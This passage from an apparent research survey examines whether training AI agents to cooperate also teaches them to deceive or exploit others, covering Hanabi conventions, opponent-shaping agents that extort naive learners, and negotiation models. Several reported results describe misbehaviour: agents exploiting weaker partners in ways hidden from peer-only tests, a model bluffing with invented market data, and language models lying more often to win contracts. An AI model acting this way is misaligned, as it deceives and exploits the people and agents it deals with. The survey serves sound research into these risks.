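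Each agent had developed a private code with its copies. In one pair, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Both codes worked well when agents played with their own copies, and nothing in the game made one code better than the other.

Hu and colleagues use a simpler game to explain why this happens. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they get 1 point, or 0.9 if it is the one lever worth less. Players who train together settle on one of the nine levers worth a full point. With a stranger, this works one time in nine, which earns an average of 0.11 points. Strangers do much better by choosing the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one that stands out, but self-play steers agents away from it because it is worth less.

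A private code isn't a general model of other minds. An agent with such a model would realise that a stranger may not know the code, watch how the stranger responds, and rely on the literal meaning of hints until they understood each other. The self-play agents had never met a partner who differed from them, so they had no reason to learn any of this. Their ability to predict their copies almost perfectly was of very little use for predicting anyone else.

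Such an agent might still be able to mislead its copies. Many Hanabi agents estimate the team's expected score after each possible move. If someone reversed the agent's goal, it could look for the hint with the lowest estimate, and its copy might then play a card that doesn't fit. This might not work well, because the agent has had little practice estimating the effects of hints it almost never gives. A stranger might read the same hint differently, so a private code probably helps an agent deceive only those who share it.

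The same caution applies outside card games. Jiang and Wang (2026) point out in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* that a negotiation assistant can reach a good deal without accurately predicting how the other person will respond. They checked 25 papers on language models and found no experiment that compared a model's forecast with a real person's response to a move the system or experimenter had chosen.

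### Training for unfamiliar partners

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, prevents partners from agreeing on arbitrary labels. During training, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player, so one player's red may be the other's blue. A code that gives red a special meaning then fails in training, as it would with a stranger. Other-play raised the average score when separately trained agents played together from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also had to predict whether their own cards were playable.

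The agents also did better with people. Twenty people from a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They scored 15.75 on average with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. But other-play doesn't prevent codes that treat all colours alike. One agent still used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to remove private codes altogether. The agent assumes when it plans that both players will play well from now on, but it interprets its partner's past moves as if they had been chosen at random. If the partner hints that a card is green, the agent concludes that the card is green and infers nothing more from the choice of hint.

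Hu and colleagues then trained level-two agents, which interpret past moves as if a level-one agent had made them. Level-one agents tend to give useful information, so a level-two agent can infer something from what its partner chooses to hint at. Each further level does the same with the level below, which adds one step of reasoning about why a partner acted as it did.

| Training method | With itself | With separately trained agents | With a bot that imitates people |
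|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents used different networks from the other agents, so their scores are only roughly comparable, but the contrast with strangers is far too large for the difference in networks to explain.

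The level-one agent makes no inferences from its partner's choices, yet it can score almost 21 out of 25 in Hanabi, a game that researchers picked because it seemed to demand theory of mind. The agent does anticipate its partner's actions, since it chooses hints according to what its partner will do with the information. But a good score in Hanabi doesn't prove that an agent reasons about why others act as they do.

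### What the agents read into a hint

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much players gain from what hints imply. For each card played, they calculated the probability that the play would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player could see, then subtracted the actual failure rate. The difference was 26.2 percentage points in pairs of human players. Among off-belief agents, it rose from 1.6 points at level one to 21.7 at level five.

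A large gap means the partner's choice of hints carried extra information, but it doesn't show that either player was thinking about beliefs. A partner that simply hints at playable cards would also produce a gap.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, found that about three quarters of the gap at level five comes from cards that agents play immediately after a hint about their colour. To a first approximation, the agents have learned a single rule, that a colour hint means a card is playable.

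When Fukushima and Puphal stopped the agents from playing the hinted card immediately, the agents often played it a turn later, so they had apparently remembered what the hint meant rather than just reacting to it. But they may have remembered only a fact about the card, without any idea of what their partner believed.

Human players also sometimes respond to a hint about one card by playing a different card that nobody has hinted at, which no level of agent learned to do. Based on the literal information alone, such plays should fail 69.6% of the time after a colour hint, but they failed only 5.7% of the time. This matches a two-player form of the finesse, in which nobody is fooled. Level-five agents rarely make these plays, yet they scored 24.16, compared with 18.52 for the average human game.

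So agents can become excellent at this cooperative game without learning the technique people find so useful. This may be due to the training method, though, since Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief agents can't express such a hint because they interpret every move as a fixed earlier agent would have meant it. The human players also came from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so many of them may have been following a rule instead of working out each finesse.

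### Language models as partners

A language model's training text may include writing about Hanabi, so the model may know about the game before playing it. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. The models coped better with unfamiliar partners than self-play agents do, perhaps because they had learned from similar texts and so shared many expectations. When one stronger model joined a team of weaker ones, the team scored higher than a team of only the weaker model but lower than a team of only the stronger one.

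Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, tried to measure theory of mind during the game. Whenever a model gave a hint, it recorded its reason and predicted how its teammate would interpret the hint. The teammate recorded its actual interpretation, and another language model judged how well this matched the reason and the prediction. Across 14 models, teams scored higher when teammates understood the reasons for hints (*r* = 0.76). Scores were less strongly correlated with how well models predicted a teammate's interpretation (*r* = 0.58), which they were also worse at.

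Cooperation in Hanabi seems to depend less on predicting how someone will interpret a signal, which is the skill a deceiver needs most, than on understanding others. However, the evidence is a set of correlations between models that differ in many ways, and more capable models may be better at both playing Hanabi and answering questions about it.

Language models can also invent private conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game that Hu and colleagues devised for off-belief learning. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, but they haven't agreed on what it means. She can also give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. With an unfamiliar partner, showing the animal is best because it guarantees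 5 points, while guessing what the light means averages zero.

Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that any meaning for the light would be arbitrary, but still used it to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning was "dog". Models did worse when told that they were playing with an identical copy. Without that information, GPT-5.2 paid to show the animal about 75% of the time. With it, GPT-5.2 did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise always switched on the light, whichever animal it saw. Hayler and colleagues attribute such failures partly to weak reasoning about what partners believe, and partly to models not noticing that no convention exists.

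More recent models do much better in some harder games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) gave models tools for writing and running code. Each model wrote a program to play a cooperative game, tested it in games with itself, and revised it. The study then paired programs from independent attempts. In one version of the card game Yokai, ordinary self-play agents scored 7.5 with themselves and 1.6 with separately trained agents. Programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 with themselves and 7.3 with programs from independent attempts. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.0 in both cases.

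In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues gave the models a description of conventions that human players use. When paired with a bot that follows those conventions, the resulting programs did better than earlier methods. They scored lower than the best specialised agents when playing with copies of themselves or with programs from other attempts. Using the programs to guide self-play training closed most of this gap and further improved results with the bot.

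Chirra and colleagues credit these results to the models' general capability. Because their parameters stayed fixed, the models didn't learn to cooperate from a shared reward in these experiments. Some of their programs nonetheless predict how partners will respond, or settle on a convention during the game.

Cooperative training might therefore mostly affect when a strong language model uses its existing understanding of partners, as Burkart and colleagues' account of human evolution would suggest.

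### Training a language model on Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues also trained a model on Hanabi and then tested it on other tasks. They used a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which is small by current standards. They trained it on about 6,000 situations from games played by OpenAI's o3. A language model had rated the possible moves in each situation, and the small model received more reward for choosing higher-rated moves.

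Its Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points, to about 12, when the game software supplied a list of what each card could be. It rose by 6.6 points when the model had to keep track of this itself. The training also helped with some other tasks:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group guessing game, first run (% won) | 61.0 | 73.0 |
| Group guessing game, second run (% won) | 60.5 | 71.5 |
| Questions about the order of events in very long texts (% correct) | 37.2 | 43.6 |
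| Competition mathematics, at least one correct answer in ten tries (%) | 73.3 | 73.3 |

In the guessing game, ten players each name a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't know how many others are playing or what the others guessed. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, because each run had 200 games and both runs showed a similar gain.

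This is evidence that cooperative skills can transfer, but it is less clear that theory of mind transferred. If all ten players try to correct the whole error themselves, the group overshoots. A player can avoid this by reasoning about what the others will do, or just by making small adjustments. The gain in following long texts suggests another explanation, that the model became better at keeping track of information, which Hanabi also requires.

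The training also differed from cooperation because the small model learned to choose moves that a judge approved of, rather than playing whole games with partners and receiving the team's score. No comparison model was trained for as long on a task without partners, so any training that rewards careful reasoning might have produced some of the gains.

Ramesh and colleagues didn't test whether the model had become better at deceiving, but they call improvements in theory of mind "a double-edged sword" that could help with manipulation as well as cooperation.

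### Is post-training a kind of cooperative pressure?

Most language models receive a different kind of cooperative training. In 2023, Max van Duijn and others compared post-training, in which developers reward a model for helpful answers, to the social rewards people get for communicating cooperatively. If the comparison holds, post-training should improve a model's theory of mind.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested this prediction on 17 models with public parameters, using 192 versions of the false-belief test based on 12 stories like the one about Sally and Anne. In half of the versions, the first character sees the second move the object and so has a true belief about where it is. Some versions ended with a phrase such as "thinks the book is in the", while others described an action, as in "goes to get the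 book from the". The researchers checked which location the model assigned a higher probability as the next word.

Post-training improved accuracy overall. Instruction training raised the odds of a correct answer to about 1.4 times those of models without post-training, and additional reasoning training raised them to about 2.1 times. Instruction training helped with false-belief stories that described an action, on which the original models had done poorly. But reasoning training made models worse at these stories, and at those in which the character's belief was true.

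The word "thinks" seems to explain much of this pattern. One model with 13 billion parameters, OLMo 2, shows the problem clearly even before post-training:

| Wording of the question | False-belief stories (% correct) | True-belief stories (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| "thinks" | 94 | 19 |
| An action, such as "goes to get" | 54 | 90 |

When the question contained "thinks", the model usually chose the object's old location, even if the character had watched someone move it. People often use "thinks" when somebody is mistaken, and the model may have learned this association from its training text. Kouwenhoven and colleagues then altered the internal activity of a smaller OLMo 2 model to mimic the word's effect. Its answers mostly shifted in the expected direction, which suggests that the association helps cause the errors.

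If a model improves only on false-belief questions, it could therefore be responding more strongly to a word, not understanding people better. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that a model shows real theory of mind only if it does well on every version.

Post-training is also only loosely cooperative, because the model and the user don't receive a shared score and developers combine rewards for helpfulness with other kinds of training. Rewarding correct reasoning has even less to do with cooperation, so we can infer little about the effects of cooperation from the losses after reasoning training. The gains from instruction training fit van Duijn's comparison better, but they are modest, and the study didn't measure whether the models became more able or more willing to deceive.

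### The missing comparison

No published study appears to train agents on a shared reward alone and then compare their ability to deceive with that of a matched control group. One of the closest, *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), trains models on hidden-role games, in which some players win by deceiving the rest.

Hanabi researchers have had little reason to test whether their agents can learn to deceive, since they mostly want agents that work well with strangers. The agents can also only play Hanabi, so the test would need a version of the game in which one player gains from another's mistakes. Hu and colleagues' off-belief agents would be convenient subjects, because they are publicly available and each level infers more from its partner's moves than the level below. If the higher levels learned to mislead a new partner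 faster than the lower levels did, it would suggest that learning to interpret a partner's hints also helps an agent exploit a partner.

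## Agents trained to influence how others learn

Two agents that share a score, as in Hanabi, don't gain from each other's mistakes. But if their interests agree only in part, one agent can gain by changing what the other learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a partner. They developed it to get self-interested agents to cooperate, and found that the same methods could exploit agents that learn in simpler ways.

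### Naive learners and LOLA

A naive learner treats the other players as a fixed part of its environment. After each batch of games, it changes its parameters slightly in the direction that would have raised its own score:

*θ*₁ ← *θ*₁ + *δ*∇₁*V*₁

Here *θ*₁ stands for the agent's parameters, *V*₁ is its expected score, ∇₁*V*₁ is how that score changes with each parameter, and *δ* sets the size of the step.

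Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of naive learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. So in any round, a player who cooperates loses 1 more point than by defecting, but saves the other player 2. Unless the other player responds to its moves, a naive learner does better by defecting, and both learners end up defecting. Over 50 runs, they lost an average of 1.98 points a round.

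Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA after the paper's title, adds a term for the other agent's next update:

*θ*₁ ← *θ*₁ + *δ*∇₁*V*₁ + *δη*(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂

In the new term, ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the direction in which agent 2 learns, ∇₂*V*₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from each change in agent 2's policy, and *η* is the size of agent 2's step. The term moves agent 1 towards policies that will teach agent 2 to behave in ways that benefit agent 1.

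Suppose B's cooperation raises the probability that A cooperates in the next round by *r*. B loses 1 point now by cooperating and gains an average of 2*r* points a round later, so B learns to cooperate if *r* is more than about a half. If A is a naive learner, its update treats B's policy as fixed and so ignores that raising *r* would teach B to cooperate. LOLA's extra term credits A for the cooperation B will learn, which is worth 2 points a round to A. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, has the highest possible *r*, 1.

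Pairs of LOLA agents lost only 1.06 points a round, and their policies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent lost 1.28 points a round and the naive learner lost 1.54. Foerster and colleagues called LOLA "a way to exploit a naive learner", although the naive learner in this pairing still did better than it would have against another naive learner.

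LOLA looks only one update ahead and assumes the other agent is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because LOLA agents try to shape others without adapting to being shaped. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested two LOLA agents in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The payoff for a crash was −100, and the agents averaged about −86 because both kept driving straight to make the other give way.

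### Learning to shape by trial and error

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, needs no formula for how the other agent learns. It treats each episode, a complete run of the repeated game, as one move in a larger game. After every episode, the other agent updates its policy and M-FOS chooses a policy for the next episode. Its reward is its total score over 100 of these updates, so ordinary reinforcement learning can find which sequence of policies scores highest in the long run.

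M-FOS lost 0.51 points a round against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, while the learner lost 2.14, more than it could have lost by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between defecting and a policy close to extortion. The learner's updates were too small for it to adapt to these switches.

In the technical sense that William Press and Freeman Dyson introduced in 2012, a player extorts another by keeping its own gain over mutual defection at a fixed multiple of the other's. Suppose A cooperates 60% of the time after B cooperates and never after B defects. A's gain is then seven times B's, however often B cooperates. B does best by always cooperating, which loses it 1.8 points a round instead of the 2 it would lose by always defecting, while A loses 0.6. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against an opponent that could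 see its next policy and work out the best response. M-FOS then lost 0.71 points a round, using a strategy close to this kind of extortion.

M-FOS agents playing each other, though, learned something close to tit-for-tat and lost only 1.01 points a round. They started training with naive partners, which other M-FOS agents gradually replaced. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also reports that training against naive learners commonly leads to exploitation, while training two M-FOS agents together leads to reciprocity.

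An agent's reward affects its behavior as much as its partner does. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, M-FOS steered every opponent tested into full mutual cooperation when it was rewarded for the average score of all players. When rewarded only for its own score, it extorted weaker learners.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) simplified M-FOS into a single network called SHAPER. Its memory covers the current episode and how the partner has changed over earlier ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER lost 0.1 points a round and its naive partner lost 2.8.

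The result was very different in a grid version of the game, where players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins and the mix they hold determines how they play when they meet. SHAPER scored 22.4 per episode and its naive partner 21.5, compared with 5.6 each for two naive learners. SHAPER picked up nearly all the coins early on, especially the defect coins, so its partner was left with mostly cooperate coins and learned to cooperate. The partner benefited, but only after SHAPER had taken away most of its other options.

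SHAPER also reacts to whether its partner is still learning. In one test, the partner stopped updating after two episodes. SHAPER then exploited the partner's fixed policy, losing 0.8 points a round while the partner lost 2.0. A version without memory of earlier episodes didn't adapt and lost 1.25 points a round.

### Shaping by language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted these methods to language models. It used the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which is tiny by 2026 standards. The model read a description of the game and answered with a single token, such as "C" or "D", without writing out any reasoning.

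The opponent updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds, using only what happened in that episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, to maximise its total score across all five. Its prompt contained the last round's moves and a count of every outcome so far, so it could follow how the opponent was changing. Garcia Segura and colleagues called the method ShapeLLM and compared it with a baseline in which both models were naive learners. After training, each pair played 100 games.

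In three of the games, the shaper can gain at its opponent's expense. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their choices match and loses a point to the other if they don't. In chicken, each player gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if both drive straight and crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3.

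The other two games reward the shaper for cooperating. In the stag hunt, players get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. The last game is the same prisoner's dilemma, except that the shaper gets 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
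| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

These are average points per round, over five training runs for each shaper and five or ten for each baseline. In every run of the chicken baseline, one naive learner ended up giving way to the other, so the average combines two unequal scores.

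The shaper's score in the prisoner's dilemma is too high for extortion alone to explain. An opponent can always get at least 1 point a round by defecting, and when it gets that much, the shaper can't average more than about 3.67. The shaper averaged 3.96 because its opponent kept cooperating when defecting would have scored higher. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while so that the opponent would keep cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing.

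Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether extra information alone could explain the advantage. They gave one naive learner a count of the outcomes in the current episode, and in the prisoner's dilemma both players still defected. They also trained new shapers against opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shapers could exploit all of these opponents, and they stopped cooperating sooner with those that were initially more cooperative.

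In the stag hunt, 90% of baseline runs ended with both players hunting hare, but when one player was a shaper, both learned to hunt stag. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the bonus also led to mutual cooperation, which nearly tripled the opponent's score even though the opponent's payoffs hadn't changed.

Not every shaping method teaches a language model to take advantage of a cooperative partner. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with another shaping method, Advantage Alignment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model cooperated with copies of itself and with a partner that always cooperated, and it defected against one that always defected. Its cooperation with the partner that always cooperated is notable because it could have exploited that partner without retaliation. But that partner never learned, so the test doesn't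 show how the model would treat a partner it could gradually train.

### One agent that extorts and cooperates

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a separate shaper for each game. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that a single agent can learn both to cooperate and to extort. They trained agents in a mixed group of naive learners and other shapers without telling them which kind of partner they faced. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents inferred the kind of partner from its behaviour, then cooperated with other shapers and extorted naive learners. When facing a naive learner, they rarely defected at first and later exploited its cooperation.

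Anyone who tested these agents only with each other would conclude that they were cooperative. Their treatment of weaker partners would stay hidden.

Meulemans and colleagues also explain why extortion can lead to cooperation. Naive partners give an agent a reason to stop always defecting, because it can earn more by teaching them to cooperate. Shapers trained only with other shapers kept defecting against each other. When two extorters meet, each does best by cooperating more, as B did in the 60% example, and both gradually move towards reciprocity.

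Exploited agents sometimes benefit too. Meulemans and colleagues trained shapers in a game where players pick apples and clean a polluted river so that more apples grow. The shapers got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods, because the river was cleaner and the agents attacked each other less.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) produced a similar result without a method designed specifically for shaping. They trained small networks that adapt during a game by using its history, without changing their parameters. This is called in-context learning, and large language models do it too. Each agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with a randomly chosen player that followed a fixed rule, and had to infer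 which kind of player it was facing.

Agents trained this way came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages:

1. An agent that trained only with fixed-rule players learned to identify a new player's rule within a game and respond in the way that paid best.
2. With that agent frozen, a new agent trained against it and learned to extort it. The frozen agent's readiness to adapt was what made it vulnerable.
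3. Two extorters then trained together, and each pushed the other towards cooperation.

The last stage was reliable with one training algorithm. With a more standard one, the agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection.

Cooperation depended on the agents having to infer who their partner was. When Weis and colleagues told agents whom they were facing, or removed the fixed-rule players, the agents ended up defecting. This is good evidence that training with varied partners can build an ability to read others, the first of the four links between cooperative training and deceit. But the agents learned to read their partners to earn more from them, and cooperation came afterwards. Early in training, they mostly defected against fixed-rule players who didn't reciprocate.

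### A shared mechanism, but little evidence of transfer

These experiments are strong evidence that one mechanism can serve both cooperation and exploitation. ShapeLLM uses the same base model and algorithm whether the shaper helps or exploits its opponent, and the two versions of the prisoner's dilemma differ only in one of the shaper's payoffs. But a shared mechanism doesn't mean that practice at cooperation makes an agent better at exploitation, or the reverse.

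Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't take a shaper that had learned to cooperate and then reward it for exploiting another agent. They tested each shaper only against the opponent it had trained with, and they adjusted settings such as the learning rate from game to game.

The best evidence of transfer is in the opposite direction, from influencing weaker learners to cooperating with equals. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, the two agents that learned to cooperate had started out as extorters. Khan and colleagues paired SHAPER agents that had trained only with naive learners. Without further training, the agents scored 16.5 each in the grid game, about three times as much as two naive learners. However, influencing a naive learner had already benefited both players in that game, so the agents may have carried over cooperative habits. Agents trained with another shaping method, the Good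 Shepherd, scored nothing when paired with each other.

To test whether cooperative training helps an agent learn to exploit others, researchers could put a shaper with a cooperative history in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a new naive learner. If the shaper learned to exploit that learner faster than a copy trained without partners did, its cooperative training must have helped. The test would need little computing power, because Garcia Segura and colleagues did all their training on a single graphics processor.

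The stag hunt would be a poor choice for the cooperative training. A shaper can succeed there by always hunting stag, because a naive partner then earns 4 by joining in and 3 by hunting hare, and soon learns to join in. The shaper doesn't need to understand how its partner learns. In the prisoner's dilemma with a bonus, a shaper that always cooperated would teach its partner to defect, so it has to make its cooperation depend on what the partner does. An exploiter has to do the same while it builds up its victim's cooperation. If cooperative practice transfers to exploitation anywhere, it should transfer from this game.

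### Is shaping a kind of deception?

An agent can steer what another learns without causing any false belief. In the 60% example, B correctly learns that cooperating gives it a higher payoff than defecting. But A's strategy leaves B only slightly better off than under mutual defection, and much worse off than under mutual cooperation. This works against B's interests, and so counts as manipulation, if we compare it with mutual cooperation but not if we compare it with mutual defection. The Cooperative AI Foundation mentions an argument that extortion is basically prosocial because it induces cooperation. It also notes that some people will lower their own payoff to punish an extorter, so the people being extorted don't always see it as prosocial.

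Khan and colleagues define all shaping as acting to "manipulate" how another player learns. That definition seems too broad for the stag hunt, where a shaper teaches its partner something true that benefits them both. SHAPER's behaviour in the grid game is harder to classify, because its partner ended up better off, but SHAPER had narrowed the partner's choices instead of giving it a reason to cooperate.

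The most exploitative shapers come closer to deception. M-FOS reciprocates until a naive learner cooperates, then exploits it while the learner continues as if reciprocity would last. If a naive learner can be said to expect anything, M-FOS gives it a false expectation and benefits from it. That would count as deception under a definition that doesn't require intention. McNally and colleagues' false cooperators used a similar strategy, but they inherited it instead of learning it.

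It is less clear that a naive learner expects anything. The naive learners in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments do have a component that learns to predict future reward, so researchers could check whether its predictions are too high when the shaper begins to defect more often. By the end of training, the predictions may be accurate again. The learner would then correctly predict that it will get almost nothing, and its mistake would be about defecting, which it rarely tries even though it would get more that way.

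None of these shapers needs to represent what the other agent believes. LOLA is given the other agent's learning rule, and agents trained with the later methods learn by trial and error which behaviour changes a partner in ways that increase their own reward. An agent could become very good at shaping how others learn and still fail a false-belief test.

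## Negotiation, persuasion and hidden-role games

Opponent-shaping agents influence each other through repeated play. An agent that can talk may change another's beliefs in a single conversation, by saying something false or by choosing which true things to mention. Negotiation, persuasion and hidden-role games therefore test more directly whether skill at understanding others helps an agent deceive them.

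### One negotiation game, three rewards

In the game Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each knows what the items are worth to itself, but not what they are worth to the other. After talking, each privately submits a proposal, and if the two proposals don't fit together, neither player scores. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, made the game cooperative or competitive by changing one number, *λ*, in each player's reward:

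*R* = *X* + *λY*

Here *X* is the player's own points and *Y* is the other player's. Suppose a split is worth 6 points to one player and 4 to the other. If *λ* is 0, they get 6 and 4, and the game is mixed-motive. If *λ* is 1, both get 10, and the game is fully cooperative. If *λ* is −1, they get 2 and −2, and the game is zero-sum.

Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, separately under each reward. In each of ten rounds, the model played 500 games with a copy of itself, and the researchers then trained it on the dialogues that scored above average.

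| Average score | Before training | Best after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-motive, with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Mixed-motive, with people | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative, with a copy | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative, with people | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Under the competitive reward, the model learned to write down what the *other* player should receive instead of its own share. Like the conventions that self-play agents develop in Hanabi, this worked with a copy that did the same, but about 95% of preliminary games with people ended without an agreement.

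This experiment comes close to testing whether cooperative practice transfers to competition, because it used the same starting model and the same game throughout. But Liao and colleagues tested each trained model only under the reward it had trained on. They didn't give the cooperative model the mixed-motive instructions to see whether it bargained better than an untrained one.

Such a test might not have shown much, because the models mostly learned to follow the rules and reach agreements. In mixed-motive games with people, scores rose with more rounds of training (*r* = 0.29), but not in the subset of games that ended in agreement (*r* = −0.04). Even after training, only 38% of cooperative games with people ended in a split where neither player could have done better without the other doing worse.

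After training, fewer of the models' messages contained lies or mistakes. GPT-4 checked the messages for lies about an item's value, impossible proposals, and proposals that contradicted what the players had agreed. The share with any of these faults fell from 27% to 6% in mixed-motive games and from 24% to 4% in cooperative ones. The models seemed to become more honest, whereas 2017 work on the same game had found that self-play increased lying. But the measure combines lies with mistakes, so a model that became less confused and lied just as often would also have scored better.

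The reward did affect how the models talked. Conversations grew shorter in the mixed-motive version and longer in the cooperative one, where the models often told each other exactly what they valued.

### Teaching a model to anticipate its counterpart

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained theory of mind directly in a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. They used four negotiation games: Deal or No Deal, a similar game about camping supplies, one about haggling over Craigslist items, and one about agreeing on a job offer.

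In one experiment, GPT-5.2 played the games and recorded at each turn its guess at the other side's goals, its own action, and the response it expected. The small model then learned to imitate these records, without reinforcement learning. A comparison model learned to imitate only the actions. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.454 |
| Untrained, told to reason about the other side | 0.353 |
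| Trained on actions only | 0.500 |
| Trained on actions and reasoning about the other side | 0.546 |

Telling the untrained model to reason about its counterpart made it perform worse, and similar instructions didn't help the models Yan and colleagues tested. Training the model to reason about its counterpart improved its results in all four games, though more than half of the average gain came from haggling on Craigslist. Hua and colleagues didn't compare this training with training on equally long reasoning about something else, so extra reasoning on any subject might have helped.

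Among the trained models, those that better predicted the other side's next action also negotiated better, while skill at inferring its preferences seems to have mattered little. A buyer can know that a seller wants a high price without knowing whether an offer of $190 will make the seller walk away.

But this is only a correlation. Training raised accuracy at predicting actions from 54% to about 84%, but accuracy at inferring preferences only from 62% to between 63% and 71%. With so little variation in preference inference, a link between it and negotiation results would have been hard to detect.

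If the result holds, negotiation may be a more direct way than cooperation to train the predictive skill that deceivers need. In the LLM-Hanabi experiments, teams' scores were less closely tied to that skill than to understanding hints. But neither study trained models in one setting and tested them in the other.

### Bluffing and transfer

Hua and colleagues also trained models to negotiate by reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for the final deal. For the Craigslist negotiations, they first had the model imitate examples. The untrained buyer was too open, mentioning its private target price in 53% of its messages. In one case, the seller listed an item at $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained model offered $209 straight away and paid $275. The trained model opened at $150, rejected an offer of $250, and paid $190.

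After the imitation stage, the trained model mentioned its target price in only 1% of messages, while references to market prices or comparable items rose from 4% to 30%. Keeping a target private isn't deception, but the model invented at least some of the market information, since the game supplied none. Hua and colleagues call this bluffing and treat it as a limitation. They describe it in the models trained on Craigslist, not in the one trained to reason about its counterpart, so it isn't evidence that better theory of mind led to lying. The model may have learned to bluff from the examples it imitated.

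Negotiating skill transferred mainly between similar tasks. Training on the Craigslist buying game raised the model's score in another buying game from 0.17 to 0.49, but training on scheduling meetings lowered its Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.17. Scheduling isn't a cooperative game here, since the two sides prefer different times, but the result still shows that practice with one kind of social task doesn't always help with another.

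Hua and colleagues think the untrained model gave away so much because developers train assistants to be open and agreeable. If so, ordinary post-training had made the model less inclined to hold things back, and brief competitive training reversed this.

### Lying to win a contract

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that improve by rewriting their own instructions. Two language models compete for a contract, and a third plays the client and chooses between them based on what they say. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500. Neither can truthfully offer what the client wants, so both have a reason to lie. An auditor, also a language model, compares the bidders' statements with the facts.

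When their instructions didn't mention deception, each of the six models made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions but won only 2–10% of contracts. Each model then played a session, reflected on why it had won or lost, and revised its strategy once. Afterwards, the models won 20–48% of contracts and made false claims in a larger share of their turns. GPT-5's share rose from 64% to 78%, and Grok 4's from 36% to 48%.

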